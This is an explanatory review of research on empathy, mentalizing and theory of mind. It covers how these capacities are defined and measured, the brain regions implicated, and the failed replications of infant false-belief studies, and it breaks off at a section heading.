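# The neuroscience of empathy, social cognition and prosocial motivation

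## What are empathy, theory of mind and compassion, and how are they measured?

Empathy, theory of mind and compassion are ways one person registers and responds to what is going on in another's mind. The idea is older than psychology. In 1759 Adam Smith wrote of "changing places in fancy with the sufferer". The phrase "theory of mind" dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees credit others with thoughts and wants. Neuroscientists began studying the subject in the 1990s, once scanners could track activity in a working human brain. Social neuroscientists now try to explain how brains represent other people's thoughts and feelings, and when this leads to a wish to help.

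In everyday English, "empathy" covers most of what these terms describe. Researchers separate them because a person can have one without another. For example, a con artist may accurately judge what a victim is thinking and feel nothing for her, and a bystander may feel sick at the sight of an accident and walk away.

### A friend gets bad news

Nadia, at dinner with her friend Joel, learns from a text message that her mother has had a stroke. Joel sees her face before he knows about the message, and his stomach tightens. If his response stops there, he has caught her fear without registering whose fear it is, which psychologists call emotional contagion. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, gives the example of a room of newborns who all start crying because one of them did.

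Then Nadia tells him the news. Joel feels something like her dread, and he knows that the dread is hers and is about her mother. This is affect sharing, which differs from contagion only in that he keeps track of whose emotion it is.

Joel also works out what Nadia thinks. She believes the last train has gone, but he knows that one more is due. To predict that she will look for a taxi, he has to reason from her belief rather than from his own knowledge. Working out what another person believes, wants or intends is called theory of mind, or mentalizing, and Joel can do it here without feeling anything. Psychologists often test it with false beliefs like Nadia's because anyone who assumes that others know what he knows will get the answer wrong.

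Joel may also want things to go well for her. This warm wish for someone's welfare is called empathic concern, or compassion, and some researchers think people can train it. A calm nurse can feel it without sharing the dread. Or Joel may find the scene unbearable, change the subject and hurry off. This is personal distress, which motivates him to relieve his own discomfort. Compassion and personal distress can look alike to an observer. De Waal describes how, when a punished infant rhesus monkey screams, other infants embrace it or pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves.

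If Joel drives Nadia to the hospital, the drive is prosocial behaviour, and his willingness to give up the evening for it is prosocial motivation. We cannot tell from the drive alone which of the feelings above, if any, led him to do it, because he might simply owe her a favour.

### What researchers call these things

Different authors have used the word "empathy" for nearly every item in that story. Adriaense and colleagues (2020) cite a count of 43 distinct definitions in research on humans alone. De Waal uses the word for everything from contagion upwards. The Vienna psychologist Claus Lamm limits it to feeling another's emotional state while distinguishing self from other. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025), Lamm adds that empathy in this sense is not inherently moral and does not automatically lead to help.

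François Quesque and Marcel Brass recruited a panel of specialists, from philosophers to neuroscientists, to agree on a shared set of terms. Forty-five took part and 43 signed the resulting paper, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly et al., 2024). Ninety percent accepted "mentalizing" as the general term for attributing mental states to oneself and others. For "empathy", 82.5% accepted a definition close to Lamm's, which equates it with affect sharing. The panel recommended replacing "cognitive empathy", a common label for understanding others' feelings, with "mentalizing", a change that 85% endorsed.

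The experts also recommended reserving "theory of mind" for one kind of mentalizing, in which a person reasons from commonsense rules about how minds work. Eighty percent of them agreed, although 66% had been using "theory of mind" and "mentalizing" as strict synonyms, and most published work still uses the terms interchangeably. No definition received unanimous support, and signatories did not have to endorse all of them.

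The lexicon has not ended the argument. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) object to any definition of empathy that requires sharing another's emotion. In their example, Anne feels sorry for Peter, who is furious about a slight that she thinks he has exaggerated. She does not share his anger, but they want to count her response as empathy. Their definition includes sympathy, compassion and the behaviour that follows. A report that a group "lacks empathy" therefore means little unless we know which component the researchers tested.

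### Nested layers or separate parts?

The dispute over terms reflects a question about how the components depend on each other. De Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston compare the components to the nested layers of a Russian doll, with what they call the perception–action mechanism at the core. When an observer attends to someone's state, the observer's own neural representations of similar states activate automatically, and bodily responses follow. This happens more easily the closer and more alike the two individuals are. By itself, the core mechanism produces emotional contagion and the copying of others' postures and movements.

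The next layer adds some appraisal of the other's situation and some separation of one's own emotion from the other's. It typically produces consolation, as when a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight. The outermost layer adds perspective-taking, which allows help that fits the other's specific need. De Waal's example is an orangutan mother who hears her youngster whimper, sways her tree towards the one where it is stuck, and drapes her body across the gap as a bridge. The outer layers rely on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and on a sharper distinction between self and other, but on this view they stay connected to the core. Without emotional engagement, de Waal writes, perspective-taking would be "a cold phenomenon" that could lead to torture as easily as to help.

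Newen and colleagues think the Russian doll model's strict ordering fails here. People with psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder can be very good at taking perspectives yet show little concern, so they seem to have an outer layer without the one beneath it. A good anaesthetist notices a patient's fear and calms it, and is probably better off not feeling it too. Preston replies that people with narcissistic personality disorder can still share feelings but do so less often or with less motivation. Defenders of the model also maintain that an observer needs shared representations only at the start, to decode the other's state, and need not consciously feel anything. This may be right, but if the shared state can be brief, inaccurate and unfelt, it is hard to say what observation would count against the model.

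The main alternative treats the components as separable. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, list sharing others' states, thinking about those states, and wanting to improve them. They report that the first two draw on brain networks with almost no overlap, a finding later refined by a meta-analysis of 188 imaging studies. Sharing involves the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, among other regions, and thinking about minds involves the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Activity in one network can also rise as activity in the other falls. This happens when a face and a story conflict, as when a man in tears has just won an Olympic gold medal. People who go by the face show more activity in the sharing network and less in the network for thinking about minds, and people who go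 by the story show the reverse.

Zaki and Ochsner are wary of their own contrast, though. Researchers who study sharing tend to use bare photographs of faces, while those who study mentalizing tend to use written stories, which biases the experiments towards finding two systems. In a study by Depow and colleagues, in which people reported on their empathy during daily life, perspective-taking, emotional contagion and concern occurred on their own only 5% of the time. Most likely, the parts can be separated but usually occur together, which makes it hard to measure any one of them on its own.

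### Asking people about themselves

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. The best known is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s. Respondents rate how well each of its 28 statements describes them. Four sets of seven statements cover perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and "fantasy", the tendency to get absorbed in the characters of novels and films.

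The index has no scale for affect sharing as such, although researchers often cite it as a measure of "affective empathy". Its perspective-taking items measure how readily people try to see things from another's side, not whether they succeed. The scales also overlap, with correlations between perspective-taking and empathic concern of about .47 to .58 in the research that Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022) review in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*. They suggest that people rating their general tendencies draw mostly on beliefs about themselves and only a little on memories of particular occasions.

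### Testing what people can do

An empathic-accuracy task tests how well people can judge what someone else is feeling. *Not As Good as You Think?* uses a typical procedure. Volunteers talk on camera about emotional events in their lives, then watch the recording and rate, moment by moment, how they had felt. Other people later watch the same video and rate the speaker's feelings on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers average both sets of ratings over two-second stretches and correlate them, so viewers score high when their ratings rise and fall with the speaker's.

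The correlation measures only how closely the viewer's ratings rise and fall with the speaker's, so a viewer who consistently rates the speaker two points too cheerful can still get a perfect score. In a variant used in *I Know How You Feel*, which follows the approach of the psychologist William Ickes, the speaker and viewer pick emotion words, and the researchers compare their choices. In *Empathic Accuracy in Female Adolescents with Conduct Disorder*, viewers also name the emotion they themselves felt during each clip, so the same session gives separate scores for understanding and sharing the speaker's emotions.

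Far more studies use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, from Simon Baron-Cohen's group in Cambridge. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region of a face. For each, the test-taker picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling, and the score is the number of correct answers. More than 1,500 studies have used it, in at least 39 languages, and the US National Institute of Mental Health endorses it as a "current best option" for assessing the understanding of mental states.

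The photographs in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test came from magazines, so nobody knew what the people in them were feeling. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* how the developers wrote the answers themselves, checked them on small groups and then gave 40 candidate items to 225 people. They kept an item if at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any single wrong one. The correct answer is therefore the most popular answer among a few hundred people in Britain. In one Chinese study, fewer than 30% chose the intended word for one item and more than 60% chose another, so the researchers changed the answer key.

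Higgins and colleagues then asked whether the 36 items measure a single ability. If they do, that ability should account for how success on one item correlates with success on others. In nine existing datasets of 558 to 9,267 people, neither a one-ability model nor a model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions fitted well, and a search for better multidimensional models found none. An earlier review of 1,461 studies found that only 37% reported any evidence on the test's validity.

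*Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?* cites several evaluations that found the Eyes test reliable, and in large samples women score higher on average than men, and autistic people lower than non-autistic people. But *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) cites 132 studies whose estimates of the test's internal consistency, a zero-to-one index of how closely responses to its items are related, range from .17 to .96. Of the estimates, 57.9% fall below the usual minimum of .70. Scores also rise strongly with vocabulary, which makes sense because the test requires telling one adjective from another. A difference between two groups on the Eyes test does reflect something real, but it takes further evidence to show that the groups differ in theory of mind.

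### How badly the measures disagree

People who rate themselves as good at understanding others ought to do better on the tests. They barely do. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-rated cognitive empathy explained about 1% of the variation in test performance, no better than self-rated emotional responsiveness did. An earlier meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues had put the average correlation at .12. (Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, here about 1.4%.)

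Sunahara and colleagues suspected that averaging across different kinds of empathy and tasks might hide a link between self-reported empathy and performance on social cognition tasks. They therefore measured perspective-taking, catching others' positive emotions and catching their negative emotions separately, and distinguished simple tasks from demanding ones. Across three studies with 2,376 people, they still found little association. How easily people identified their own emotions predicted their task scores better than self-reported empathy did.

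Random measurement error cannot account for this weak correlation. Such error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliabilities are .8 for the questionnaire and .6 for the test, an observed correlation of .12 implies a true correlation of .17, which is still small. In a preregistered study of 700 Americans, Wendt and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model that removes this error and found a correlation of .05.

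A gap that large could come from a fault in either the tests or the questionnaires, and Wendt and colleagues conclude that both are faulty. Their mindreading tests correlated .85 with general cognitive ability, which suggests that the tests largely measure intelligence. Questionnaire scores correlated with how well people thought they had done. In a commentary, *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, Conway, Long and colleagues question how the study sorted its tasks and raise the deeper problem that many mindreading tests have no ground truth, meaning no independent fact about what the other person was thinking. Empathic-accuracy tasks come closest to having one, but it consists of what speakers report about themselves.

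### What brain evidence can and cannot show

Many researchers treat activity in particular brain regions as a marker of sharing another person's feelings or of mentalizing. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Blood flow rises a few seconds after nerve cells become more active. The smallest unit fMRI measures, the voxel, is typically a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of cells. If the same voxel responds when Joel is in pain and when he watches Nadia in pain, the same cells may be responding both times, or different cells within the voxel may be. Comparing the fine pattern of activity across many voxels can help researchers tell these possibilities apart, but it still does not show single cells.

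Recording from single cells removes that ambiguity. An electrode thinner than a hair picks up the firing of one neuron, so researchers can tell which events that cell responds to. The method suits monkeys and rodents, but in humans it is mostly limited to patients who have electrodes implanted to locate the source of epileptic seizures. It samples a few cells among billions, and like fMRI it shows only that activity correlates with a task.

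A region may be active during a task because the task requires it, because it monitors other regions, or because thinking about people brings up memories. Lesion studies test whether a region is necessary by comparing people who have damage to it, usually from a stroke or surgery, with people who do not. If the patients fail false-belief problems but can follow equally complicated stories that do not involve beliefs, that is good evidence that the region is necessary for reasoning about beliefs. The evidence is stronger if damage elsewhere produces the opposite pattern, because a difference in difficulty could not explain both results. But strokes do not follow anatomical borders and can cut fibres that serve distant regions, and the brain reorganises afterwards.

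Transcranial magnetic stimulation can also disrupt the brain, but mildly and reversibly. Pulses from a coil on the scalp briefly disturb the cortex beneath it, so researchers can test healthy volunteers with and without the disturbance. The pulses can reach the TPJ, but the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, the regions that matter most for affect sharing, lie deeper and are hard to target. The effects also spread to connected regions, so a change in behaviour is not always caused by disrupting the area under the coil.

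Researchers can also alter the process without altering the anatomy. Lamm's group gave volunteers a dummy pill they believed was a painkiller. According to the National Academies proceedings, the pill reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's pain, and a drug that blocks the body's opioids cancelled the effect. Scans that only show overlapping activity cannot provide this kind of evidence.

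The second limit is that brain activity alone does not show what a person was thinking. Reasoning about beliefs activates the TPJ, but concluding from TPJ activity that someone was reasoning about beliefs is a reverse inference, and its strength depends on what else activates the region. Suppose, with invented figures, that the TPJ responds in 80% of belief tasks and 40% of attention tasks, and that the two kinds of task are equally common. The probability that TPJ activity came from a belief task is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two in three. Zaki and Ochsner note that the TPJ probably also helps redirect attention to unexpected events, and that the mPFC is often active in uncertain decisions that involve no other person.

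Even with a good behavioural test, brain activity can't be read as a score for empathy. *Tracking emotions in the brain* scanned people during the empathic-accuracy task and compared each person's brain activity when they were more and less accurate. Greater accuracy went with more activity in the back part of the TPJ and several temporal regions, but less in the paracingulate gyrus, a strip of the mPFC, which most accounts include among the regions for thinking about minds.

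## How does the brain work out what another person thinks?

The standard test of reasoning about beliefs is a short puppet show, the Sally–Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for it. Five-year-olds choose the basket, while three-year-olds confidently choose the box, where the marble really is. Rebecca Saxe, in *The right temporo-parietal junction*, a chapter from around 2010, reports the same shift across hundreds of studies, from industrialised countries to hunter-gatherer societies, although experiments with infants hint at an earlier understanding.

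To pass the test, a child must understand what a belief is, keep two versions of the world in mind, and hold back the tempting answer, the marble's true location. This also makes brain scans hard to interpret, because a region might be active due to the last two demands rather than to thinking about Sally's belief.

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, compared adults' brain activity during two kinds of story with the same structure. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche when it is really a Ford, and the reader has to work out what Emily thinks the car is when she sees it. In the other, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film develops. The reader has to work out where the apple is in the picture. Both stories involve a representation that doesn't match reality, but only in the first is it a person's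 belief. Subtracting activity during the photograph stories from activity during the belief stories should leave the activity specific to thinking about beliefs.

In whole-brain scans of 21 people, the subtraction left activity in the TPJ on both sides, along with parts of the mPFC, the right temporal lobe and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Difficulty can't explain the result, because volunteers answered the photograph questions more slowly. The TPJ also wasn't responding to people in general, because descriptions of how tall a person was raised its activity no more than descriptions of the solar system. Stories about what a girl's parents wanted for her birthday raised it more.

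The size of the difference is less certain. In seven people scanned in two separate experiments, belief stories raised the TPJ signal by 1.6% and photograph stories raised it by 0.7%. But Saxe's later chapter reports that activity in the right TPJ stays at its resting level in response to photographs and maps.

### The mentalizing network

Studies using different stories, cartoons and scanners have repeatedly found roughly the same regions, called the mentalizing network. Researchers agree much less about what each region does. Saxe proposes that the right TPJ holds the content of the thoughts we attribute to others, which lets us conceive of someone "thinking" or "wanting" something. The left TPJ also responds to misleading signs, and people with damage there fail both false-belief and false-photograph problems, so it may process representations of any kind.

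The back part of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe, responds to the sight of simple actions, such as a hand reaching for a cup. The temporal poles, at the front tips of the same lobes, may bring in knowledge about people and situations. The precuneus belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people remember their past or imagine things. Proposed roles for the mPFC range from separating another person's belief from reality to tracking an opponent's strategy.

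Zaki and Ochsner's contrast between a network for sharing feelings and a network for thinking about minds came from two research literatures with different conventions. In *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020) sorted the evidence by brain activity instead. They divided 188 imaging studies, with 4,207 participants, into 11 kinds of task and computed an average brain map for each kind. An algorithm then grouped the most similar maps, and three groups gave the best fit.

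| Group | Tasks | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | False-belief stories; judging personality; strategic games | mPFC and anterior cingulate, precuneus, TPJ, front of the temporal lobes |
| Affective | Watching pain; watching emotional faces; deliberately sharing a feeling; Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Insula, lower frontal lobe, areas for movement and touch |
| Combined | Judging feelings from a person's story; reasoning about emotions; predicting actions from intentions; animated shapes that seem to interact | Temporal lobes, TPJ, precuneus, left insula |

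Brain activity during the Eyes test resembles the activity seen when people watch others in pain. This fits the suspicion that the test mostly measures how well people recognise emotions, although its developers presented it as an advanced test of theory of mind.

The results support the two-network picture only in part. The cognitive and affective maps correlate at .46, while the combined map correlates at .80 with the cognitive map and .76 with the affective one. Tasks that require both kinds of processing seem to recruit both sets of regions. The grouping of tasks is also somewhat unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 5,000 times, each time dropping one random study from every task, the tasks about predicting actions often moved to the cognitive group. They also did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of null results to go unpublished.

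### Is the TPJ for beliefs or for attention?

As Zaki and Ochsner noted, the TPJ also seems to help redirect attention. For example, the right TPJ becomes active when a target appears on the left after an arrow has pointed right. People with strokes there have trouble redirecting attention, and many ignore the left side of space. Stories about false beliefs tend to contain a surprise, so the region might be responding to the surprise rather than the belief.

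Saxe argues that two neighbouring patches handle attention and beliefs. In a 2009 study, Scholz and colleagues gave the same people both kinds of task and found that the activity for attention lay about 10 millimetres above the activity for beliefs. Each patch's position varies between people by more than that. Most imaging studies warp everyone's brain to a common shape and average the results, which would blur the two patches together even if they were separate in every individual.

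*In sync through laughter?*, a study of how people's brain activity aligns when they interact, cites a review reporting that stimulating the right TPJ changed both how people redirect attention and how they distinguish themselves from others. This result fits either view, because if Saxe is right about the two patches, stimulation aimed at one probably reaches the other.

Experiments that hold the stimulus constant provide better evidence against a pure attention account. Saxe and colleagues showed volunteers a stick figure and told them to treat it either as a pointer, like an arrow, or as a person with thoughts. The pictures and button presses were identical, but the right TPJ was more active when volunteers treated the figure as a person. Stories that state a true belief outright also activate it as much as stories that state a false one, though a true belief doesn't clash with reality.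 This finding is also a problem for a newer proposal, mentioned in *In sync through laughter?*, that the TPJ detects matches and mismatches.

Part of the right temporoparietal junction probably responds more when we think about other people's thoughts than when we think about other things, but it sits beside, and may partly overlap, tissue that redirects attention.

Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which Rebecca Saxe linked to thinking about other people's thoughts, reveals little about what the other person believes. Her group found the same average activity for good and bad beliefs, well-founded and ill-founded ones, and sensible and absurd ones (that swimming is a good way to cool off, or to grow fins).

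### Single cells that track a belief

To find out whether cells carry the content of a belief, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded from eleven patients who were awake during surgery. The patients, most of whom had tremor or Parkinson's disease, were having electrodes implanted deep in the brain as treatment. While inserting the electrodes, the surgeons could record from the upper part of the mPFC, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), for a few minutes at a time.

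The patients listened to stories about eight seconds long and answered a question after each. For example, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In a matching story, you and Tom photograph the jar before you move it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture. In other stories, Tom's belief stays true because you open the jar but leave it in place.

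The team recorded 212 cells. Of these, 42 (20%) fired differently depending on whether the question was about a belief or a physical fact, and 49 (23%) fired differently for true and false beliefs. An algorithm using the combined firing of the 42 cells identified the type of question 83% of the time. Using the 49 cells, it told true beliefs from false ones 78% of the time. Chance was 50% for both. These accuracy figures apply to cells the researchers had already selected as informative, not to the region as a whole.

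Two controls make the result more convincing. Only 11 of the 49 cells also distinguished accurate from outdated photographs, so most were not simply responding to a change. In four other patients, cells that distinguished another person's true beliefs from false ones performed no better than chance (49%) when the patients imagined holding a false belief themselves.

Decoding the content of the belief was harder. The researchers sorted the items in the stories into six categories, such as foods, animals and containers. From the cells' firing, the algorithm could tell one category from the rest 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. In 36% of cases, against 6.25% by chance, it correctly identified all four of the following: whether the question concerned a belief, whether the belief was false, whether it was about what an item was or where it was, and the item's category. Though well above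 chance, this is far from decoding a complete belief such as "Tom thinks the jar is on the table".

The cells' activity also tracked how well patients did. Decoding accuracy for true and false beliefs was 72% when patients answered correctly and 56% when they answered wrongly. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation, and many cells in the same area carried information about physical facts. Lesion studies can test whether people need this part of the brain to work out what others think.

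### Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex

Studies gave mixed results on whether damage to the medial frontal lobes impairs theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In 2004 Bird and colleagues described a woman with extensive damage to both sides of this region who scored normally on four of five theory of mind tests. Other studies found impairments, but most had 15 patients or fewer and used stories, cartoons or faces.

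In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) tested 33 people with mPFC damage, 16 with damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people of similar age. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding from a burst aneurysm at least two years earlier. Participants played 150 rounds of the inspection game, in which an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when inspected or for shirking when not inspected. Otherwise the employee earns nothing and the employer gets the points. Everyone played the employee against an algorithm fitted to earlier human play, but believed that the employer was a person in another room.

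Let *p* be the probability that the employer will not inspect. Working is then worth 50(1 − *p*) points on average and shirking 50*p*, so working is better by 50 − 100*p*, and the employee should shirk whenever *p* is above one half. The skill lies in estimating *p*. A player who uses "fictitious play" simply watches the employer and nudges *p* up or down after each move. A player who uses "influence play" also considers what the employer must be concluding. If I have shirked three times running, the employer has probably noticed and is about to inspect, so I should now work. The researchers' model updates *p* after each round as follows:

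new *p* = old *p* + η × (surprise at the employer's last move) + κ × (expected effect of my own last move on the employer)

The weight κ (kappa) measures influence play, and a player whose κ is zero only watches what the employer does. Players with higher values tended to earn more (a correlation of .52), so thinking about the employer's beliefs seems to have helped.

People with mPFC damage had much the same κ as everyone else. The Bayes factor was 9.24, meaning that the data were about nine times as likely if the three groups were equal as if they differed. For total earnings it was 7.98. Both are conventionally considered moderate evidence, just short of strong. A separate analysis found no spot in the brain where damage went with a lower κ. The result also held for the 17 patients whose damage reached both sides of the brain, which makes it less likely that an intact half was compensating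 for the other.

The patients with mPFC damage were slower, however, by about a quarter of a second per choice (the Bayes factor for a difference among the groups was 10.23). In the model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. A higher threshold accounted for the delay, as though the patients needed more evidence before choosing. Their threshold was higher than that of healthy people (Bayes factor 5.92), but the comparison with the other brain-damaged patients was nearly uninformative (1.13 in favour of no difference), so the slowing may not be specific to mPFC damage.

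The evidence for intact mentalizing also has weaknesses. The model with influence play fitted only slightly better than one in which players learn from their own rewards and ignore what the employer is thinking. The difference averaged 1.1 points per person on the standard index of fit, which is weak evidence about any individual. The injuries were small, averaging 2.3 cubic centimetres, and the type of aneurysm most of these patients had tends to damage the lower mPFC more than the upper part, where Jamali's team recorded. Still, this is the largest test of its kind, and its results make it hard to argue that the mPFC as a whole is necessary for reasoning about what an opponent believes. Cells there can track beliefs without being the only ones that do, and other regions had at least two years to take over. The finding does not extend to motivation, since other lesion studies have linked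 the mPFC to people's willingness to help.

### Stimulating the temporoparietal junction

Only three of Hsieh's patients had damage reaching the TPJ, too few to test whether it, rather than the mPFC, is responsible for strategic mind-reading. The best clue comes from Hill and colleagues, who in 2017 combined the same game with magnetic stimulation of healthy volunteers' brains. They identified the right TPJ as the core region for the influence update, the part of the calculation that κ measures. Together with Hsieh's result, this suggests that strategic mind-reading depends more on the TPJ than on the mPFC.

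Studies that pass weak electrical currents through the scalp have given less consistent results. *Online HD-tRNS Over the Right Temporoparietal Junction Modulates Social Inference* (2025) found that stimulation changed people's inferences about a partner but not how well they coordinated their movements. However, the experimenters did not stimulate a second site for comparison, and they knew who was getting the real current. Controls help show how specific an effect is. *The Causal Contribution of the Cerebellar Hemispheres in Social Mentalizing* (Ferrari, Paternò and colleagues, 2026) found that disrupting the right side of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, made people worse at judging a character's mental states. It also made them worse at judging the character's physical features, which suggests that this region has a general role in thinking.

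Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating empathy with tDCS*, ran two experiments, with 76 and 120 people, using an electrical current meant to make the right temporoparietal junction more excitable. In the first, volunteers who received the current were better at telling painful scenes from harmless ones when they rated how the person in the picture felt, but their ratings of their own discomfort did not change. In the second, volunteers watched people describe events in their lives. Those who received the current felt they understood the speakers better, but they reported no more concern for them and caught no more of their emotion.

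This pattern would be expected if understanding others and caring about them can occur separately. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the key statistical test in the first experiment only just reached significance (*p* = .043), and the second experiment measured how well people thought they understood others, which is a poor guide to how well they do. Neither experiment tested reasoning about beliefs.

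## How did the ability to read minds arise in children and in evolution?

Children begin to pass spoken false-belief tests, such as the Sally–Anne task, at about four. In 2005 the psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants of 15 months already seemed to understand false beliefs. Infants that young can't answer questions, so the researchers measured how long they looked at events, since infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The infants watched a woman search for an object that had moved without her knowledge. They looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched in the old one.

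Until then, most psychologists thought children built up an understanding of belief over several years, with help from language and growing self-control. If infants already understand belief, three-year-olds must fail the Sally–Anne task for some other reason, and part of the ability may be innate.

But the experiment's result could have a simpler explanation. Young children tend to assume that someone who doesn't know the answer will get it wrong. So an infant who had registered only that the woman was ignorant would also be surprised to see her find the object, even without knowing where she thought it was.

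### Predicting with the eyes

To rule out this reading, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, tested whether toddlers could predict where a mistaken person would search. Each child sat on a parent's lap and watched a screen while an eye tracker recorded where the child looked. On the screen, a woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each with a closed box in front of it. A puppet bear put a ball in the left-hand box, the windows lit up with a chime, and after a pause the woman reached through the left window for the ball. The bear then put the ball in the right-hand box, and the windows lit up again. The researchers kept only the children who looked at the right-hand window before she reached through it, because these children had apparently learned what she wanted and what the light meant.

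In the test, a phone rang and the woman turned away, and the bear took the ball off the screen before she turned back. Then the windows lit up. Because the ball was gone, its real location gave the children no reason to look at a window.

Half the children saw the woman watch the bear move the ball from left to right and miss only its removal, so she should have believed it was on the right. The other half saw her turn away before the move, so she missed that too and should have believed the ball was still on the left. A child who looked where the ball had last been would look to the right in both versions, which would be wrong in the second.

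Seventeen of the 20 children looked first at the window that matched the woman's belief, nine out of ten in one version and eight out of ten in the other. Southgate and her colleagues suggested that older children fail the spoken test because they misunderstand it. When asked where Sally will look, a three-year-old may think the question is about where the marble is.

### The result does not replicate

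Eleven years later, *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reported a new attempt with children and adults, using newly filmed close copies of the videos. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) used the original videos in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and two of the original researchers, Southgate and Gergely Csibra, took part.

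| Study | Participants | Tested | Kept for analysis | First look matched the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | Two-year-olds | 36 | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | Two- and three-year-olds | 48 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | 25-month-olds | 78 | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Kampis and colleagues | Two-year-olds | 160 | 49 | 22 (45%) |
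| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | Adults | 115 | 54 | 36 (67%) |

Most of the toddlers in the Copenhagen and Budapest replication were excluded from the analysis before it reached the question of belief. Of the 90 who paid enough attention, only 49 (54%) looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was, which is about what guessing would produce. If the children were guessing, those who looked at the correct window were not necessarily predicting anything. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They add that their own result doesn't show that toddlers lack this ability, because the videos failed to elicit predictions of any kind.

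It is still unclear what produced the original result. If 20 children each chose between two windows at random, a split of at least 17 to 3 in either direction would occur about once in 390 experiments. That is unlikely in any one study, but less unlikely across a field in which striking results are easier to publish.

The record for adults is also poor. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, gave 119 adults four well-known tests that infer belief reading from eye movements, using the original videos. In the bear-and-ball test, adults looked at the correct window when the ball had last been there, and at the wrong window when it had last been elsewhere. People would do the same if they were following the ball and ignoring the woman's belief. The adults in Munich, however, got the harder version right.

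Only one of the four tests replicated fully, and its videos contained two cues to the correct side. In the practice trials, the object always went to the side that would later be correct, and in the test, the actress turned towards that side just before the researchers began measuring. When Kulke and colleagues removed both cues, the effect disappeared. Scores on the four tests also did not correlate reliably with one another, which is odd if they all measure one ability. Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019) later made the scenes more realistic in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, but the original results still did not appear.

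### Low-level cues and heavy demands

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes explains both the original successes and their fragility by arguing that general processes such as attention and memory can produce looks that seem to reflect mind reading, which she calls "submentalizing". For example, a moving object or a turning head may draw the eye to the side that happens to be correct. She thinks there is one theory of mind, which children acquire slowly, partly through language. Another sceptical proposal is that infants use a rule that people search where they last saw things, which lets them predict behaviour correctly without any notion of belief.

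Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?*, tested the low-level account by letting the woman watch the whole sequence, including the removal of the ball. She then knew that both boxes were empty, so her beliefs gave viewers no reason to favour either window. Adults and five-year-olds still looked longer at the window by the ball's last location, as Heyes would predict. But when the woman had missed both the move and the removal, adults looked longer at the window that matched her belief. A simple habit of following the ball would not produce this result, so neither theory predicts both findings.

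Defenders of early mind reading argue that even these tests demand too much. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, found that preschoolers' and adults' eye movements correctly predicted where a mistaken person would search when the object left the scene, but not when it stayed in the other box. They argue that people start by assuming that others share their beliefs, which is usually correct, and must then override that assumption. Adults can work out where a mistaken person will search, so their failure shows that eye movements don't always reveal what someone understands. This makes both the negative and the positive results harder to interpret.

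There is also a middle position. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that an infant could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether another person knows something. An infant could recognize that Sally doesn't know the marble's new location without representing her false belief about where it is.

### The ManyBabies 2 experiment

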